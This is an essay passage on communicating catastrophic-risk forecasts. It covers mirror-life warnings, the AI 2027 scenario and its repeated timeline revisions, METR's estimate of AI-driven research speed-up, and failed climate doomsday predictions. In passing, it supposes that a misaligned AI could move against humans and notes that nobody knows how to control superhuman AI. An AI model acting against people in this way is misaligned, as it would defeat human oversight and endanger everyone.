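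Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science* (2024) summarised this as a warning not to create them "until more is known". That condition is much weaker, because it could be met by scientists learning that mirror bacteria are even more dangerous than the warning suggested.

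A biologist could object that the original condition is too strong, because it is very hard to prove that an organism nobody has made would be harmless. In most research, such a rule would stop useful work because of a fear alone. It is easier to defend here because Adamala and colleagues argue that the foreseeable benefits are limited and that other methods could supply most of them. They also recommended no new restrictions on much of the related research, including work on mirror molecules for medicine. If they are wrong about the danger, the world loses little by waiting, but the release of a mirror bacterium may be irreversible. The rule would be much harder to defend for a technology with large benefits.

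The condition is also vague, because "compelling" could mean almost anything. Adamala and colleagues suggested studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which doesn't require a living mirror organism. But they didn't say which results would reassure them, or by how much. They could have written:

> If these studies show that human immune systems respond well to mirror molecules, we will lower our estimate of the danger to people. We would still oppose creating mirror bacteria until we had similar evidence for animals and plants.

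They could also have named something that would make them more worried, such as signs that somebody could build a mirror bacterium in less than ten years. They did ask governments to review the restrictions regularly as science progresses, and they invited other experts to challenge the analysis. Astrobiology.com's *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* mentions planned meetings to scrutinise the analysis, including at universities in Britain and Singapore. Such an invitation is most useful if critics know in advance what they would have to show.

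### *AI 2027* and the date in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI. It has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors wrote that they were depicting one of many possible futures and had made it concrete so that people could later judge who was right.

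Co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a specific statement is less likely to be true than a vague one. It can still be worth working out, even if it is unlikely. A story with a hundred details will almost certainly get some of them wrong, so readers need to know which parts the authors would bet on.

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a prediction with a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of it is only 30%. The total first passes 50% in 2029,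 which is the median.

A co-author had admitted some of this at the start, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working. They kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and "because it would be annoying to change". The co-author also wrote that a misaligned AI could move against humans "as early as 2030", so even the scenario didn't put the end of humanity in 2027.

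When the forecasts moved later, some newspapers reported that experts had pushed back the date of the apocalypse. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, objected to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Inc's headline said that an expert had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027", which got both the outcome and the level of confidence wrong. Several articles also exaggerated the change by comparing the old modal year with a new median. Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 was nearly four years later than the old modal year of 2027, but his median had moved by only about two and a half years.

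The project accepted part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. It deserves a bit more blame than it accepted, since the title is the part of a forecast that most people see, and a note inside the document can't do much to correct it.

The project's own list of past forecasts is much more informative than the headlines. AGI in this table means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

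| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row comes from subtracting the "about 1.5 years" by which both men said their medians had moved. Kokotajlo's median fell from around 2070 in 2018 to about 2030 by late 2020, a much larger change than the ones that made headlines.

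The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave specific reasons for the change in April, so readers who disagreed with the new dates could see which assumption to dispute. The length of task that AI could complete was growing faster than the forecasters had thought, and Kokotajlo was impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought that to replace a company's programmers, an AI would need to manage coding tasks that take a person three years, and he lowered that to one year. His median for such an AI moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

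In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's forecasts had hardly changed. It also acknowledged that the team's documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government action, while some of the team had been assuming there would be none. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as was technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer but harder to check, because if governments or companies slow AI down, a missed date won't show whether the forecast was wrong.

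### Back to 2027

The forecasts moved again on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they meant roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AGI, in the sense used in the table, would arrive before 2028.

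Their main reason was a report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, on progress at Anthropic. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. Progress with only the AI-driven part of the extra speed would therefore be

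1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as before, which is the figure that Lifland and colleagues used. But when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the 1.9 became anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Keeping the guess of 80%, the AI-driven pace would then be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.5 times the old one.

Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the key data as proprietary. OpenAI published richer data about its own models and found only a small increase in speed on a similar measure.

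Lifland and colleagues handled much of this revision well. They dated it, explained it and asked for corrections. They also disclosed that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November 2026, and listed possible reasons it had been wrong. But the title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", sounds more certain than the forecasts beneath it. "After All" also suggests they had originally predicted 2027 with confidence, which they had spent months denying.

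Some critics thought they had moved too far. Karthik Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argued that the findings concern the automation of AI research and don't show that an AI that excels at such research would soon excel at everything else. Many people with later forecasts doubt that it would. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cited OpenAI's data on real work inside the company, where the length of task that AI could handle had grown much more slowly from June to October than the original scenario implied.

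Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the revision went in the right direction but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He advised rejecting any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that fails if the important events come later. This is sensible for anyone who relies on a forecast that has changed this often. A government that prepares only for 2027 will look foolish in 2029 if nothing has happened, and may be unwilling to prepare for 2030.

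### Deadlines that have passed

*Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) examined 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61%) had passed their dates without the catastrophe. Carnegie Mellon University's *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) adds that about 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that didn't mention uncertainty tended to have more search results, so the public was more likely to come across the overconfident ones.

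The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. According to the university's summary, the apocalypse is "always about 20 years out". But individual forecasts varied widely. At least 37 of the later ones had expired, even if all 11 early ones had too, so more than half of the later forecasts put the catastrophe less than 21 years away.

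A forecast can be sound even if its date keeps moving. If the chance of a disaster were 3.4% every year, there would be an even chance of it within 20 years, and after a quiet decade there would still be an even chance within the next 20. An honest forecaster could repeat that estimate indefinitely. This reasoning wouldn't excuse Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who according to Rode described environmental collapse as a near certainty, or Prince Charles, who warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" by a particular date and set a new one when it passed.

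Rode and Fischbeck say that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure". Strictly, this is true only of forecasts of human extinction, because anyone who checks one will find that it failed, whether the danger was large or small. People could live through the collapse of an ecosystem and see that the forecast had been right, so a failed forecast of collapse counts against the forecaster in the ordinary way.

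An unbroken run of survival is therefore weak evidence against a modest estimate of extinction risk. Suppose an alarmist puts the chance of extinction over the next 20 years at 90%, a worried person at 1% and a sceptic at 0.01%. If humanity survives those 20 years, the evidence favours the sceptic over the alarmist by about ten to one, because the sceptic gave survival almost a 100% chance and the alarmist gave it only 10%. But the worried person gave it 99%, so the evidence barely favours the sceptic over the worried person. Humanity would have to survive about 230 such periods, or 4,600 years, for the evidence to count as heavily against the 1% estimate as 20 years of survival counts against the 90% estimate. Even this may overstate the evidence, because nobody could have observed extinction.

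The 48 expired forecasts are a good reason to distrust people who predict the end with certainty, but they give little reason to distrust someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%. The forecasts also aren't 48 independent tests, because some forecasters made more than one.

Rode and Fischbeck recommend "thinking small". Rode argues in the university's summary that forecasters have to earn trust with small predictions before anyone will believe their large ones. Fischbeck wants scientists to forecast more kinds of climate measurements, regularly and with stated uncertainty, so that people can learn how accurate each forecaster is. They also warn against tying a sound prediction about the climate to a dramatic one about society. If the sea rises as forecast but people adapt and avoid the predicted flood, the missing flood discredits the correct sea-level forecast. Sagan had a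 similar problem when his forecast for South Asian farms failed, although some of the cooling he expected occurred near the fires.

*AI 2027* came from a team that had followed this advice to some extent. Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario in August 2021, and by the team's account it correctly predicted $100 million training runs and American controls on AI chip exports, though it got many other things wrong. Such a record shows that a forecaster understands the field and is willing to be checked, but it can't show that the forecaster is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy was unrelated to views on long-term risk.

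### Keeping a record

A forecaster needs to say when an estimate was made as well as when the event is expected. "Kokotajlo expects AGI in 2027" was accurate in January 2025 and out of date by that February. The forecaster should also keep to one outcome and one measure, or say when either changes. The AI Futures Project has given dates for an AI that replaces programmers, one that replaces AI researchers and one that matches experts at almost everything. Someone who compares an April estimate for one of these with a November estimate for another will see an apparent change of mind, even if the forecasters' views stayed the same.

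The list of signs is most useful if it includes a date for checking them again. Otherwise a forecaster can wait indefinitely for bad news and never count its absence as evidence. The forecaster should publish the result even when it is dull, as Lifland and colleagues did in August. If people hear about an estimate only when it goes up, they can't tell a real increase in danger from a habit of announcing bad news.

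A forecaster who lowers an estimate will give opponents something to quote, as climate scientists found when they retired their most extreme emissions scenario. People may forgive a false alarm, but they can't judge one fairly if nobody explains which part was false. Thompson and Schneider's revision left the danger of famine in place, and a person who remembered only "autumn" would have missed it. It is therefore worth saying what hasn't changed, preferably before giving the new number. The forecaster who said 2% in November 2026 might write a year later:

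> November 2027: I still want AI companies to slow down, although I have lowered my estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 from 2% to 1.5%. I said last year that I would raise it to 4% if outside researchers showed that AI had doubled the speed of research at a leading company, and they haven't. I still don't think anyone knows how to control an AI much smarter than people. I'll review this again in November 2028.

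The request to slow down and the lower estimate are in the same sentence, which makes the lower estimate harder to quote alone.
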